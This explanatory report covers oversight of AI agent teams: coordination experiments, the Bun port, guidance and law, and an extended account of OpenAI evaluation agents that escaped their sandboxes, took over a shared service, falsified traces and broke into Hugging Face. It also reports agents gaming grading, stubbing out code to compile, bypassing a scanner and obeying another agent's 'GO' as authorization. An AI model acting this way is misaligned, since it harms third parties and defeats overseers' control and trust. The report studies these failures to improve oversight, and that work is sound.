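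Suppose three players each choose 20 and the target is 75. Their total is 60, and they learn that it is 15 too low. If each tries to fix the whole error by adding 15, the total jumps to 105, which is 30 too high. If each then subtracts 30, the total falls to 15. Each correction would work if only one player made it, but when all three make it, the error doubles every round. The group would have hit the target if each player had added 5, or if one had added 15 and the others had kept their numbers.

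The researchers compared DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all now old, with human groups from a 2011 study. They ran 18 sessions of ten games, matching the human groups' sizes and targets. The table gives the average number of rounds to a solution, counting an unsolved game as 15 rounds. The ranges cover groups whose members all used the same model, with and without instructions to reason step by step.

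| Group size | Feedback | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | Size of error | 4.3 | 5.0–11.3 |
| 2–3 | Direction only | 9.3 | 6.7–9.0 |
| 4–7 | Size of error | 8.7 | 8.1–15.0 |
| 4–7 | Direction only | 10.8 | 7.6–12.5 |
| 10–17 | Size of error | 11.1 | 11.6–15.0 |
| 10–17 | Direction only | 12.9 | 12.4–14.6 |

People made much better use of the exact error than the models did. On average, a human group that was off by 10 changed its total by about 7.7, which brought it closer without overshooting, while the models changed theirs by about 13.9. As human groups got close to the target, more of their members kept the same number, but the models kept switching. In the largest human groups, 19% of players kept one number for an entire game when they knew the size of the error, while no model did. People also got faster over successive games, but the models improved little or not at all.

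The table also contains exceptions. In groups of two or three with only directional feedback, every model was faster than the people. Hayler and colleagues found that models matched human results in another game, where partners must infer what a hint means. The number game therefore shows a specific weakness in these models rather than a general inability to coordinate.

Maini and colleagues partly changed the behavior by training another model, Qwen2.5-14B, with a reward for keeping its number when it gave a coherent reason. Versions that kept their numbers some of the time often solved more games than versions that almost always or almost never kept them. Instructing the original models to adopt consistent roles had no systematic effect.

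A shop could get similar oscillations if several agents managed its stock. If each agent saw that the warehouse was 100 kettles short and ordered 100, the shop would end up with far too many, and all the agents might then cancel their orders. This could happen even if each order was within its agent's spending limit.

### Lost minorities and shared errors

The ability to agree can become a disadvantage when agents judge a case together. Pitre and colleagues found that majorities in agent debates sometimes overruled correct minorities, and Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite a 2025 paper by Wynn and others that describes how pressure to agree can cause this. Kim and colleagues cite a finding by Smit and others that debate doesn't reliably beat simpler methods, such as asking one model several times and taking its most common answer.

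A shop can protect a minority by having each reviewer record a verdict before seeing the others' and by letting any one of them block a payment. But this works only if the reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose three automated reviewers check every payment, each approves 10% of the bad ones, and a payment goes through only if all three approve. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three approve a bad payment is

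0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If they always make the same mistakes, the chance is 10%, and the second and third reviewers add no protection. Between these extremes, let s be the share of bad payments that fool all three for the same reason, such as a doctored photograph that none of them can recognize. The reviewers' other errors are independent. To keep each reviewer's total miss rate at 10%, its miss rate on the remaining bad payments has to be q = (0.1 − s)/(1 − s). The joint miss rate is then

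s + (1 − s)q³

| Share of each reviewer's misses that all three have in common | Bad payments that all three approve | Out of 300 bad payments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.3 |
| One-fifth | 2.1% | 6 |
| Half | 5.0% | 15 |
| All | 10% | 30 |

Even if the reviewers share only a fifth of their misses, about 20 times as many bad payments get through as the shop would expect if their errors were independent. Letting any reviewer block a payment also causes more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly blocks 5% of good payments and these errors are independent, the three together block about 14% of good payments. A majority vote would cause fewer false alarms, but it would let through 2.8% of bad payments if the reviewers' misses are independent and still 10% if they are identical.

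Copies of one model are likely to share errors, because they have the same training and often read the same text. Maini and colleagues noticed that copies in the number game sometimes made identical guesses, but this doesn't show how often copies would miss the same fraudulent refund. To estimate that, the shop could give all its reviewers the same set of known bad payments and count how many every reviewer misses.

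Using different models should reduce shared errors, but a mixed team may perform worse in other ways. In the number game, mixed groups showed more varied behavior but didn't finish faster. In a small test on web research, Kim and colleagues found that centralized teams of mixed models scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. Decentralized mixed teams scored 2.0 points higher, largely because of their stronger member. The agents in these tests worked together. Reviewers who vote separately don't need to coordinate, so a shop has more reason to mix models among its reviewers than among the agents that do the work.

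### What supervision would add

None of the four main experiments had a version in which a person supervised the agents. Maini and colleagues compared people with models as players, which doesn't show how well a person would manage a group of models. Khatua and colleagues mention three other projects, Co-Gym, HULA and HAI-Eval, that study settings in which people arbitrate, but they tested only agents working without people. Poor results for unsupervised teams therefore don't show how much a supervisor would help. A developer who read the coding agents' messages might have noticed the contradictory default setting or skimmed past it as the agents did.

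*CooperBench* gives a rough idea of how much a supervisor could have helped. One GPT-5 agent completed 48% of the tasks, and a pair completed 28%. A supervisor who removed every coordination problem without helping with the programming might have raised the pair's rate to about 48%, a gain of 20 percentage points. But the company could get the same improvement by giving both features to one agent. To justify the cost of supervision, a supervised pair would have to complete more tasks than that agent or finish sooner, and the experiment didn't score speed.

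A rule could prevent other failures. In the number game with exact feedback, a designer could allow only one player to change its number after the first round. That player would correct its number by the reported error, and the group would finish in round two, provided the player could choose a large enough number. Human groups of two or three took more than four rounds on average. Nobody tested this rule, and it works only because the designer knows in advance how the agents' actions combine. The shop could also put one agent in charge of ordering kettles. It would be harder to write a rule for two coding agents who disagree about what a feature should do. A useful experiment would therefore add a human supervisor to such tasks and compare the result with an unsupervised pair and a single agent.

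## Field trials and incidents with little or no supervision

Some companies have let large groups of agents work for days with one supervisor or none. These projects weren't controlled experiments, so they can't show what more or less supervision would have changed. But they involved real software and, in one case, a real break-in, and their dates show how long people took to notice a problem.

### Eleven days of translation

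Bun, which Anthropic bought in December 2025, is a popular tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how copies of Claude translated it from the programming language Zig into Rust in May 2026. Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had made Bun crash. The original had 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments. Sumner, who created Bun, ran about 50 automated workflows over 11 days, with up to 64 agents working at once. He puts the cost at about $165,000 and estimates that the work would have taken three engineers a year.

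In a typical workflow, one agent did a piece of the work and two others looked for faults in it. These reviewers saw only the change, not the first agent's reasoning. A fourth agent then applied the corrections. Before the main run, Sumner spent three hours with Claude on a translation guide and tried the process on 3 of the 1,448 files. The finished program also had to pass Bun's existing test suite, which makes more than a million checks on each of the systems he lists. Sumner confirmed by hand that the tests were running.

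He also monitored the agents for most of the 11 days, reading their output and changing their instructions when he saw a mistake. But he can't have read all of the million lines the agents added. At one line per second, that would take 280 hours, and 11 days have only 264. He mostly corrected recurring mistakes. For example, when he asked the agents to get the code to compile, they started replacing troublesome functions with empty ones and writing long comments to defend their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

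Two minutes into the main run, agents that shared a working folder began to set aside or discard one another's changes. Sumner forbade the commands responsible and divided the agents among four copies of the project. An instruction was enough for this problem, but some of Bun's tests can use up a whole machine's resources. He wanted "stronger isolation than 'please'" for those, so he had the operating system limit what each test could use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

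The agents worked on a separate branch of the code, and Sumner himself merged it into the main version. The merge came before the release, which left time to find faults before most users received the new version. This resembled a permission scheme that requires human approval only for the most consequential step.

The port caused 19 known regressions (features that had worked before and no longer did), or about one for every 28,000 lines of the original. All have since been fixed. Most came from code that looks alike in the two languages but behaves differently. In one case, an instruction ran in the developers' debugging version but disappeared from the version built for users. The test suite and the two reviewers had missed all 19. Sumner reports that the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one.

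Claude Code has used the Rust version since June, and Willison (2026) found the names of the Rust source files in his installed copy. This confirms the software is in wide use. The figures for the time saved and the number of faults come from Sumner, who works for the company that makes the model.

### Six days of research

The online shop has no test suite that can mark every refund as right or wrong. Its problem is closer to the one in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), which gave agents six days, thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major AI conference. The papers' original authors then graded the results.

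The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either research question. Two papers are a small sample, and an author may prefer their own approach. But someone who has worked on the question for months is also hard to impress with a merely plausible report.

The Bun agents got an error message whenever their code failed to compile or failed a test. But an agent with an open research question can run its experiments correctly for six days and still be working on the wrong thing. Permissions and harm checks don't help with this, because the agent may do nothing forbidden or dangerous. An evaluation at the end finds the problem, but only after the company has spent the money. Likewise, the shop can expect software to confirm that its agent paid the right card, but it will need someone who knows kettles to judge whether the agent is asking customers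 sensible questions.

### Steps that add up

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed failures that the company's tests before deployment had not captured. IT Brief UK describes one from an internal evaluation. OpenAI had told the model to report its results only in Slack, a workplace chat service, but the model followed the benchmark's public instructions, which asked for results to go on GitHub. It spent about an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, then posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

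In another case, the model bypassed a security scanner while telling the user it was doing so. OpenAI concludes that each step can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the combined result. The cracked-kettle fraud works the same way, but in OpenAI's case the agent itself puts the steps together and can learn from each refusal what the approval system fails to catch.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. It also gave users a better view of what the model was doing and more ways to control it, then restored limited access. The episode counts against relying on tests alone, since the failures appeared only in use. It also shows a company withdrawing access to an agent after bad results and restoring some of it under closer monitoring. OpenAI's summary gives no figures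 for how often the new monitoring catches a bad sequence.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 20, 2026, the day OpenAI published that account, its investigators connected a far more serious incident to other OpenAI agents that had been taking one of the company's tests. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had announced on July 16 that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems.

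The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden string of text as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the tasks. Some of these tasks are probably impossible, because the flaw the agent is supposed to use doesn't give access to the hidden text.

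Each agent worked in a sandbox that was supposed to keep it away from the internet and other agents. It could install software through an internal service that all the agents shared. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber requests because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. Auto-review wasn't running, and neither were the monitors that OpenAI uses elsewhere to read its models' written reasoning. The only remaining safeguards were the sandbox and ordinary security alerts, which staff looked into when they went off.

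METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, reconstructs what happened next. On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could find it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

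According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

### Good coordination toward an unauthorized goal

In the controlled experiments, pairs of agents often failed to add two features to the same program. The ExploitGym agents coordinated much better. Some looked for weaknesses, some for login details, and others organized the work. One agent took over another's notes because it had more computing budget left, then sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work traceable to this coordinator.

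The agents also developed words for claiming a job, asking others to wait and vetoing a plan. To get results that would help the group, some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task. METR believes the group reached several goals that no single agent could have. The agents also had conflicts, such as when some ignored requests to pause and blocked other agents' work.

Nobody had authorized the communication or the goal. Better coordination would help with the shop's return labels, and researchers usually treat it as an improvement, but a channel that lets the courier agent correct the refund agent can also spread a bad idea from one agent to hundreds. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part.

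The agents' shared goal also rested on a mistaken belief. They had worked out how to produce the hidden text by cheating, but they thought the scoring software would read their traces and reject an answer obtained that way. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the text, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone. Adding more agents didn't correct the mistake.

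In one exchange involving escalation, an agent was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems when it noted that its task didn't extend to outside systems and stopped. A second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization and went ahead. The first agent had asked before acting, as a well-designed agent should, but the agent that answered had no authority to approve the action. The shop's payment system would therefore have to check who approved a refund, since the refund agent might accept a "yes" from the courier agent.

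A few agents left the message board after recognizing the activity as an attack, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. These refusals did little to protect Hugging Face, because the remaining agents could continue without them. If 1,000 agents each have a 90% chance of refusing a harmful plan, about 100 will still take part.

The agents' interest in fooling the scoring software also affected the records. METR found at least 96 traces, about 7% of those it examined, in which an agent had falsified part of the record of its actions. All were small and obvious tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing. An auditor should therefore compare an agent's trace with a record the agent can't reach, which in the shop's case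 would be the bank statement.

### Noticed, understood and stopped

Parts of this behavior had been visible for weeks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others.

On May 12, during a training run, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. Others found it and began to reply. They did not need to exploit a software flaw, because OpenAI had given them all access to the shared service so that they could install programs. A permission check on each action would not have blocked the messages, since the agents were allowed to use the service. By late May, agents had also reached the internet from runs that were meant to be cut off from it, and an internal team had observed both the messages and the internet access.

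On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the shared service. A security tool raised an alert on related activity the next day. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the service as a message board, but advised that the run could continue. On July 4, the agents' heavy use brought the service down. This time, investigators found the takeover. They closed the routes they knew about and rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages. The leaders of that response didn't know how significant the message board was. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7, and the agents had a new message board by July 8.

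| What agents did | Began | Noticed | Stopped | Public no later than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanged messages without permission | May 12 | Late May, by an OpenAI team | Early July, when OpenAI rebuilt the service; resumed July 8 | August 5 |
| Took control of the shared service | June 26 | Related activity June 27; the takeover itself July 5 | July 5 | August 26 |
| Broke into Hugging Face | July 11 | By July 13 by Hugging Face; July 20 by OpenAI | July 13, by Hugging Face | July 16 by Hugging Face, without naming a culprit; July 21 by OpenAI |
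| Broke further into OpenAI's own network | July 13, after attempts from July 9 | July 19 | From July 19 | August 5 |

How quickly the incidents seem to have come to light depends on which dates are compared. The public heard about the break-in at Hugging Face only five days after it began, but learned about the messages, the earliest sign of trouble, almost three months after the first one. OpenAI itself took nine days to discover that its agents had broken into another company.

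Counting harm only over the exposure window assumes that a company fixes a fault as soon as it finds one. That assumption failed twice here. Staff noticed the messages after about two weeks, but the agents went on using the board for more than a month. The June 27 alert came within a day of the takeover, but the agents kept control for another eight days. To estimate harm, a company has to count the days until somebody stops the failure. If a clerk at the shop reports the cracked-kettle fraud on Monday but the manager doesn't read the report until Friday, the count has to run to Friday.

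The alert of June 27 also came two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but stopping the run might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI paused its cyber evaluations in July and repaired the faults it had found, and the agents then found others. A longer pause would probably have helped only if somebody had understood that agents in separate sandboxes were working together.

Hugging Face detected and ended the attack before OpenAI, which operated the agents, knew about it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught the attack without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 20, OpenAI's investigators made the connection when they found Hugging Face login details among files that the agents had stored. OpenAI (2026) published its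 first account the next day.

METR also found that many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on July 12. It suspects that some outside process ended their runs, but doesn't know which. This accidental stop may have limited the damage more than any of OpenAI's safeguards did.

### Would periodic checks or a person have been enough?

About 54 hours passed between the creation of the main message board and the first successful access to Hugging Face's servers. If the shop had a failure that developed this fast and audited its agents at one random moment each week, the chance of an audit falling inside the period would be

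54/168 = 0.32, or 32%

A daily check would always fall within that period at least twice. The auditor would still have to look in the right place, and would be unlikely to check a message board that nobody knows about.

A person couldn't have approved each message, because reading 70,000 messages at ten seconds apiece takes 194 hours, and the agents sent them in about 121. But one look would have shown that supposedly isolated agents were talking to one another. Supporters of human monitoring expect people to notice this kind of failure, and people at OpenAI did notice it, in May and again in June. Oversight failed afterwards, when they had to decide what it meant and who should act.

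OpenAI has also checked what its other safeguards would have done. In preliminary experiments, Auto-review flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that the company tested. Agents attacked outside systems less than 1% as often when they had the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. OpenAI says its current monitors of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

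These results favor automated review, but OpenAI, whose own safeguards were missing, obtained them after studying the attack. It acknowledges using hindsight to make its monitors better at recognizing this kind of behavior, and it reports the results without false-alarm rates. An extra day's warning helps only if the people who receive it stop the run, and in June they decided not to.

Auto-review might also have missed the beginning, since the first messages used access the agents already had. It could have recognized the later attack on another company much more easily than a note asking for a missing file.

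### How OpenAI responded

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym evaluations and began removing the agents' access to its network. By July 23, staff reported shutting down all work involving the research model's family. On July 29 they found another version of the model still in light use and shut that down too. A company that relies on an emergency stop therefore needs an up-to-date list of what is running. The shop could freeze its refund agent within a minute but miss a copy an employee had set up for weekend returns.

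OpenAI's new permissions are much tighter. It now requires high-risk work to run inside separate virtual machines behind two independent layers of network limits, and it is isolating, restricting or replacing services that several agents share. It had tested the old sandbox, but the agents found previously unknown flaws. Limits enforced by software work only if the agent can't find a flaw in that software. A refund agent with no hacking skill is unlikely to find one in the payment system, but a cyber agent whose whole task is to break software may well find one, so for that agent a second barrier matters more than a stricter rule at the first.

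OpenAI is also building tools that use its own models to attack its sandboxes repeatedly and report any weakness. These tools periodically evaluate the limits on the agent instead of the agent itself. Testing the agent can't replace this, because an update to a shared service can create a weakness between two tests.

Monitoring has grown as well. OpenAI now requires automated monitors on all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra-class models, named after what was then OpenAI's next major release, the requirement covers all tool use. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. The most serious alerts page somebody at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

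In June, staff saw a genuine problem and let the run continue because they judged that it didn't need to stop. Under the new rule, if such an alert counts as severe, they would have to pause the run unless they could show that nothing was wrong. This will also stop some harmless research, and OpenAI hasn't said how often that happens. The company eventually wants software to shut down severe cases without waiting for a person, so stopping an agent would be automated too.

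OpenAI has also changed its training, because it found that earlier training had rewarded cheating. In one task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program without seeing the original found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high mark. Such behavior became more common as training went on. OpenAI is now adding tasks that reward an agent for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and others that teach it to distrust instructions from agents with no authority. The shop could make the same mistake if it promoted its refund agent based on the number of complaints it closed, since the quickest way to close a complaint is to grant the refund.

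OpenAI also temporarily paused one kind of training for its latest models intended for release. When it published its findings on August 26, its largest planned run was still on hold. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's added urgency to both the incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the highest level of cyber risk in OpenAI's safety framework. The incident alone therefore can't explain how much OpenAI slowed down.

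### Runs that nobody reports

The 700 attackers don't establish a failure rate. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the message board were at most 6% of them. But the agents weren't independent trials. Most attackers had read the same messages, and hundreds followed after one agent succeeded, so the attack is statistically closer to one failure than to 700. METR's sample also contains only agents that found the board, so it doesn't show how the others behaved.

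The test conditions were unusual too. The models were good at hacking, their normal safeguards were off, and many had tasks they couldn't complete. Of the tasks agents discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved. Agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part. A shop's refund agent works under almost none of these conditions, but it could easily receive an impossible task, such as refunding a card that the bank has closed, so it should have a permitted way to give up.

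Successful trials are just as hard to generalize from. Sumner didn't expect the Bun port to work when he started it. If the agents had produced a useless program after a week, he could have deleted the branch, and few people would have heard about it. Companies also have little reason to publish an account of an agent that booked couriers for six months without trouble. The published cases are therefore mostly impressive successes and serious failures, and nobody knows how many ordinary runs went unreported.

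Outsiders also see only part of a serious failure. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and depended on the company for its data. The traces were so long that the researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read much of the material. They found that it sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the outside review to the period from July 7 to 13. METR gives a starting date of June 26, but nearly all the traces it read were from July 7 or later. Either way, the review did not cover the messages in May or the quality of OpenAI's response, so the public account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI.

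According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should establish, among other things, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether the developer's remedies address the causes. METR's review of this incident covered neither question.

Regular figures on ordinary runs would fill more of the gap than another detailed account of a disaster. OpenAI could publish how many runs its new monitors covered, how many alerts they raised, how many of those were real and how long staff took to stop each run. If 10,000 independent runs passed without any unauthorized access, the rule of three would put the rate below about 0.03%. That calculation would require OpenAI to count all agents sharing a service as one run, and to have monitors good enough to detect an agent that got out.

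## Expert guidance and legal requirements

Until companies publish such figures, anyone deciding how closely to watch an agent has to rely partly on what experts recommend and what the law requires. Laws also limit what human monitoring a company may replace, but a legislature can require a stop button without knowing whether anyone would press it in time.

### The Singapore Consensus

In May 2026, Singapore hosted a conference of AI researchers, developers and officials. It led to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and to a companion report on managing the risks of agents. The report sets out ten principles, including giving an agent only the permissions its current task needs and making sure people can always stop it.

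The contributors believe people can't approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. They recommend that people make decisions at set points, chosen by how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is. They would combine approval points, live monitoring, review of actions in batches, and oversight assisted by other AI systems. In the shop, a clerk might approve refunds above $50, respond to alerts during the day, and review the small refunds together each evening after a model has flagged the unusual ones.

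The contributors would relax the approval requirements for an agent only as it proves reliable. The promotion rules in *The Digital Apprentice* and AWS's design are based on the same idea. The contributors give no figure for how much reliable work is enough.

Three of the other principles concern evaluation. "Validated deployment" means setting criteria for releasing, updating and withdrawing an agent, with stricter criteria for agents that have more autonomy or do more sensitive work. The contributors stress that approving an agent once isn't enough, and they want independent evaluators to test agents in conditions like those they will work in.

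"Runtime assurance" means checking that an agent in use still behaves as it did when it passed its tests. Suppose a customer persuades the refund agent to remember a false rule that returning customers needn't send photographs. This may affect every later refund, even though the model and its instructions haven't changed. A monthly test on a fresh copy of the agent would miss the problem, because the copy wouldn't have the false rule in its memory. The contributors recommend checking new information before an agent stores it, saving earlier versions of its memory, and monitoring the agent with software that doesn't rely on the agent's own reports.

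"Multi-agent stability" covers failures that arise between agents. Companies should test agents together even if each has passed alone, and limit how far an error can spread, for example by capping how many agents can run at once. Joint tests are harder when the agents belong to different companies, since neither company may want to reveal how its agent works. The shop would have this problem if it tested its refund agent with the courier company's booking agent.

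The contributors consider some of these practices much more mature than others. Limits on permissions are among the best established because they come from ordinary computer security. Testing and deployment have fewer established methods, and the security of multi-agent systems and of the outside tools that agents rely on is still a research problem. The contributors also say that governance lags behind the way companies grant and adjust autonomy, so there are few settled rules for applying the widely supported principle that agents should earn autonomy.

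The companion report treats it as a sign of convergence when several organizations recommend or adopt the same practice. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the organizations aren't independent. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contributed to the Consensus, and the companion report uses their companies' documents as examples of good practice. It also cites guidance from national cyber-security agencies and Singapore's agent framework. IMDA wrote that framework and helped organize the Consensus. Even agreement among fully independent organizations would show only that many people find a practice sensible.

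The companion report also leaves out an important danger, that an agent could work exactly as its developers built it and still pursue the wrong goal. It does cover agents that malfunction or that someone compromises or misuses.

### Official guidance

In the January 2026 version of Singapore's framework, IMDA lists four situations in which a company might require human approval: high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behavior (such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median), and anything else the user has chosen to approve. Although IMDA gives payments as an example of an irreversible action, it evidently accepts spending tiers, under which a clerk might not need to approve a $38 refund, because elsewhere it describes an arrangement in which an agent needs approval only for payments above a preset amount.

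IMDA also recommends monitoring agents in real time, mostly with software. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one might pause the agent until a person reviews it. Regular audits and continued testing after deployment supplement this monitoring. At IMDA's loosest level, audits can replace human approval but not real-time monitoring.

The framework also asks companies to check the human approvers. In May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies, IMDA added advice to monitor how often people override an agent and how long they take to respond. A clerk who answers every request within two seconds probably isn't reading them. A low override rate is harder to interpret unless the company also plants a few bad refunds among the real ones.

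National cyber-security agencies are more cautious. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That probably rules out an agent that pays customers and reads their home addresses. The agencies also suggest considering whether a repetitive task is worth doing at all, since dropping it may be less risky than automating it.

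The agencies recommend expanding an agent's autonomy in steps for suitable tasks, while keeping human oversight. Continuous evaluation should determine when to widen or narrow the agent's permissions. People should also be able to watch and interrupt the agent, approve certain decisions beforehand, and audit and reverse its work afterwards. For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest approval by several agents, which helps only if the agents make different mistakes. For high-stakes actions, they suggest adding a human approver.

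One of the agencies' hypothetical examples shows why occasional reviews of permissions aren't enough. A company gives a customer-support agent broad access and checks its permissions only when the agent starts up. An attacker then takes over a scheduling tool that the agent uses. The agent still relies on the old permission checks, which lets the attacker reach account data and move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. If the system had checked permissions at every request, it could have blocked the misuse as it happened, whereas a monthly audit might find it weeks later.

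The agencies acknowledge that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. They still recommend both human monitoring and evaluation, along with automated checks, so that no single safeguard has to work every time. They don't report testing the combination.

Later Australian advice is similar. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* lists human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions, continuous monitoring, and autonomy that increases only as assurance measures mature. In an August notice about an incident, ASD (2026) recommended keeping a person involved to review, approve and monitor an agent's actions. The Digital Transformation Agency, which sets technical standards for government computing, describes its new rules for agents as a way to allow more autonomy while maintaining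 human oversight and control (DTA, 2026).

| Guidance | When a person approves | Oversight during the work | Place of periodic evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore Consensus companion report | At set points, depending on risk, sensitivity and reversibility | People and independent software | Added to live oversight, and used to decide when to relax approvals |
| IMDA | For high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, or when the user asks | Mostly software, which calls a person when needed | Added to live monitoring; can replace human approval at the loosest level |
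| ASD and partner agencies | For certain decisions and high-stakes actions | People, with help from monitoring tools | Added to live oversight, as continuous evaluation |

### Human oversight under EU law

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when something goes wrong, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. They must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. The oversight measures must suit the system's risk, autonomy and setting. Article 26 requires a company that uses such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

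Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face on camera, where two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, a person must be able to intervene during use, even if the system normally acts without approval.

These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a law that took effect in July postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will start on December 2, 2027, for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

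Paying refunds isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 wouldn't prevent the shop from running its refund agent on spending tiers and monthly audits. But suppose the shop also uses an agent to screen job applications, which is on the list. The agent may rank applicants and reject the weakest on its own, but it needs a manager's approval to invite anyone to an interview. An auditor checks 200 rejections once a month. Between audits, nobody reviews the rejections or is responsible for stopping the agent.

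That arrangement would probably not comply. If the agent began to reject everyone with a gap in their employment history, it could turn away 50 people a day, or 1,500 in a month, before anyone noticed. The permission tier wouldn't help, because it allows rejections without approval. The audit might reveal the pattern, but only after many of those applicants had lost their chance at a job.

The shop could keep the tiers and audits if it added effective oversight during use. It might hold each day's rejections until the evening and have a trained manager review them, with software flagging unusual patterns. The manager would need the authority to reverse a decision and stop the agent, and enough time to do the job properly. Nobody knows how little attention would satisfy the law, since regulators haven't yet had to enforce Article 14.

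The Act also requires the provider to keep collecting information on how a high-risk system performs after release. EU law therefore requires both human oversight and continuing evaluation of these systems, so a company can't replace one with the other.

### Audits of developers and tests of agents

Illinois's SB 315 and California's auditor registry both concern independent audits. An audit of an AI developer covers different things from an evaluation of a deployed agent. An auditor might find that a developer ran every safety test it had promised and protected its models from theft, but that wouldn't show how often the shop's refund agent accepts a doctored photograph. The agent's error rate also depends on the instructions, tools and permissions the shop has added and on the customers it serves.

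Conversely, if the refund agent handles 300 test complaints correctly, the shop learns nothing about whether the developer's own sandboxes are secure. A company that presents an audit of its model supplier as an evaluation of its agent has therefore not evaluated the agent.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for third-party evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to hosting them. The news agency ANI reported in September that Sam Altman, who leads OpenAI, had pledged to match that commitment.

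Embedded evaluators could see things that a short outside review misses. For example, METR's review of the attack on Hugging Face did not cover the agents' first messages in May, which an evaluator already working at OpenAI might have seen. But OpenAI's own staff noticed those messages and the activity continued, so an embedded evaluator would need more than access to records. The company would have to respond to the evaluator's warnings within a set time, or let the evaluator report them to somebody outside who could act.

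Both promises are voluntary, and neither would send an evaluator to the shop. To learn about its own agent, the shop would need the kind of independent test that the Singapore Consensus recommends, run with the agent's actual tools and realistic complaints.

### The dispute over human control

Some researchers think that no amount of testing justifies removing human control altogether. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face argue that the risks to people grow as users give up more control. They grade agents by how much the model decides, from programs that only use it to process text to agents that can write and run new code beyond any limits people have set. They oppose developing the last kind and think agents that remain partly under human control offer a better balance of risks and benefits.

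They argue that the convenience gained by removing an agent's last limits isn't worth losing the means to correct errors that nobody foresaw. An agent that works within limits can already answer customers all night and pay small refunds. Better permissions may not solve the problem, because an agent that can run any code may find a way around the software that enforces them. OpenAI's agents got around such software in 2026 before they attacked the company where Mitchell and colleagues had written their warning.

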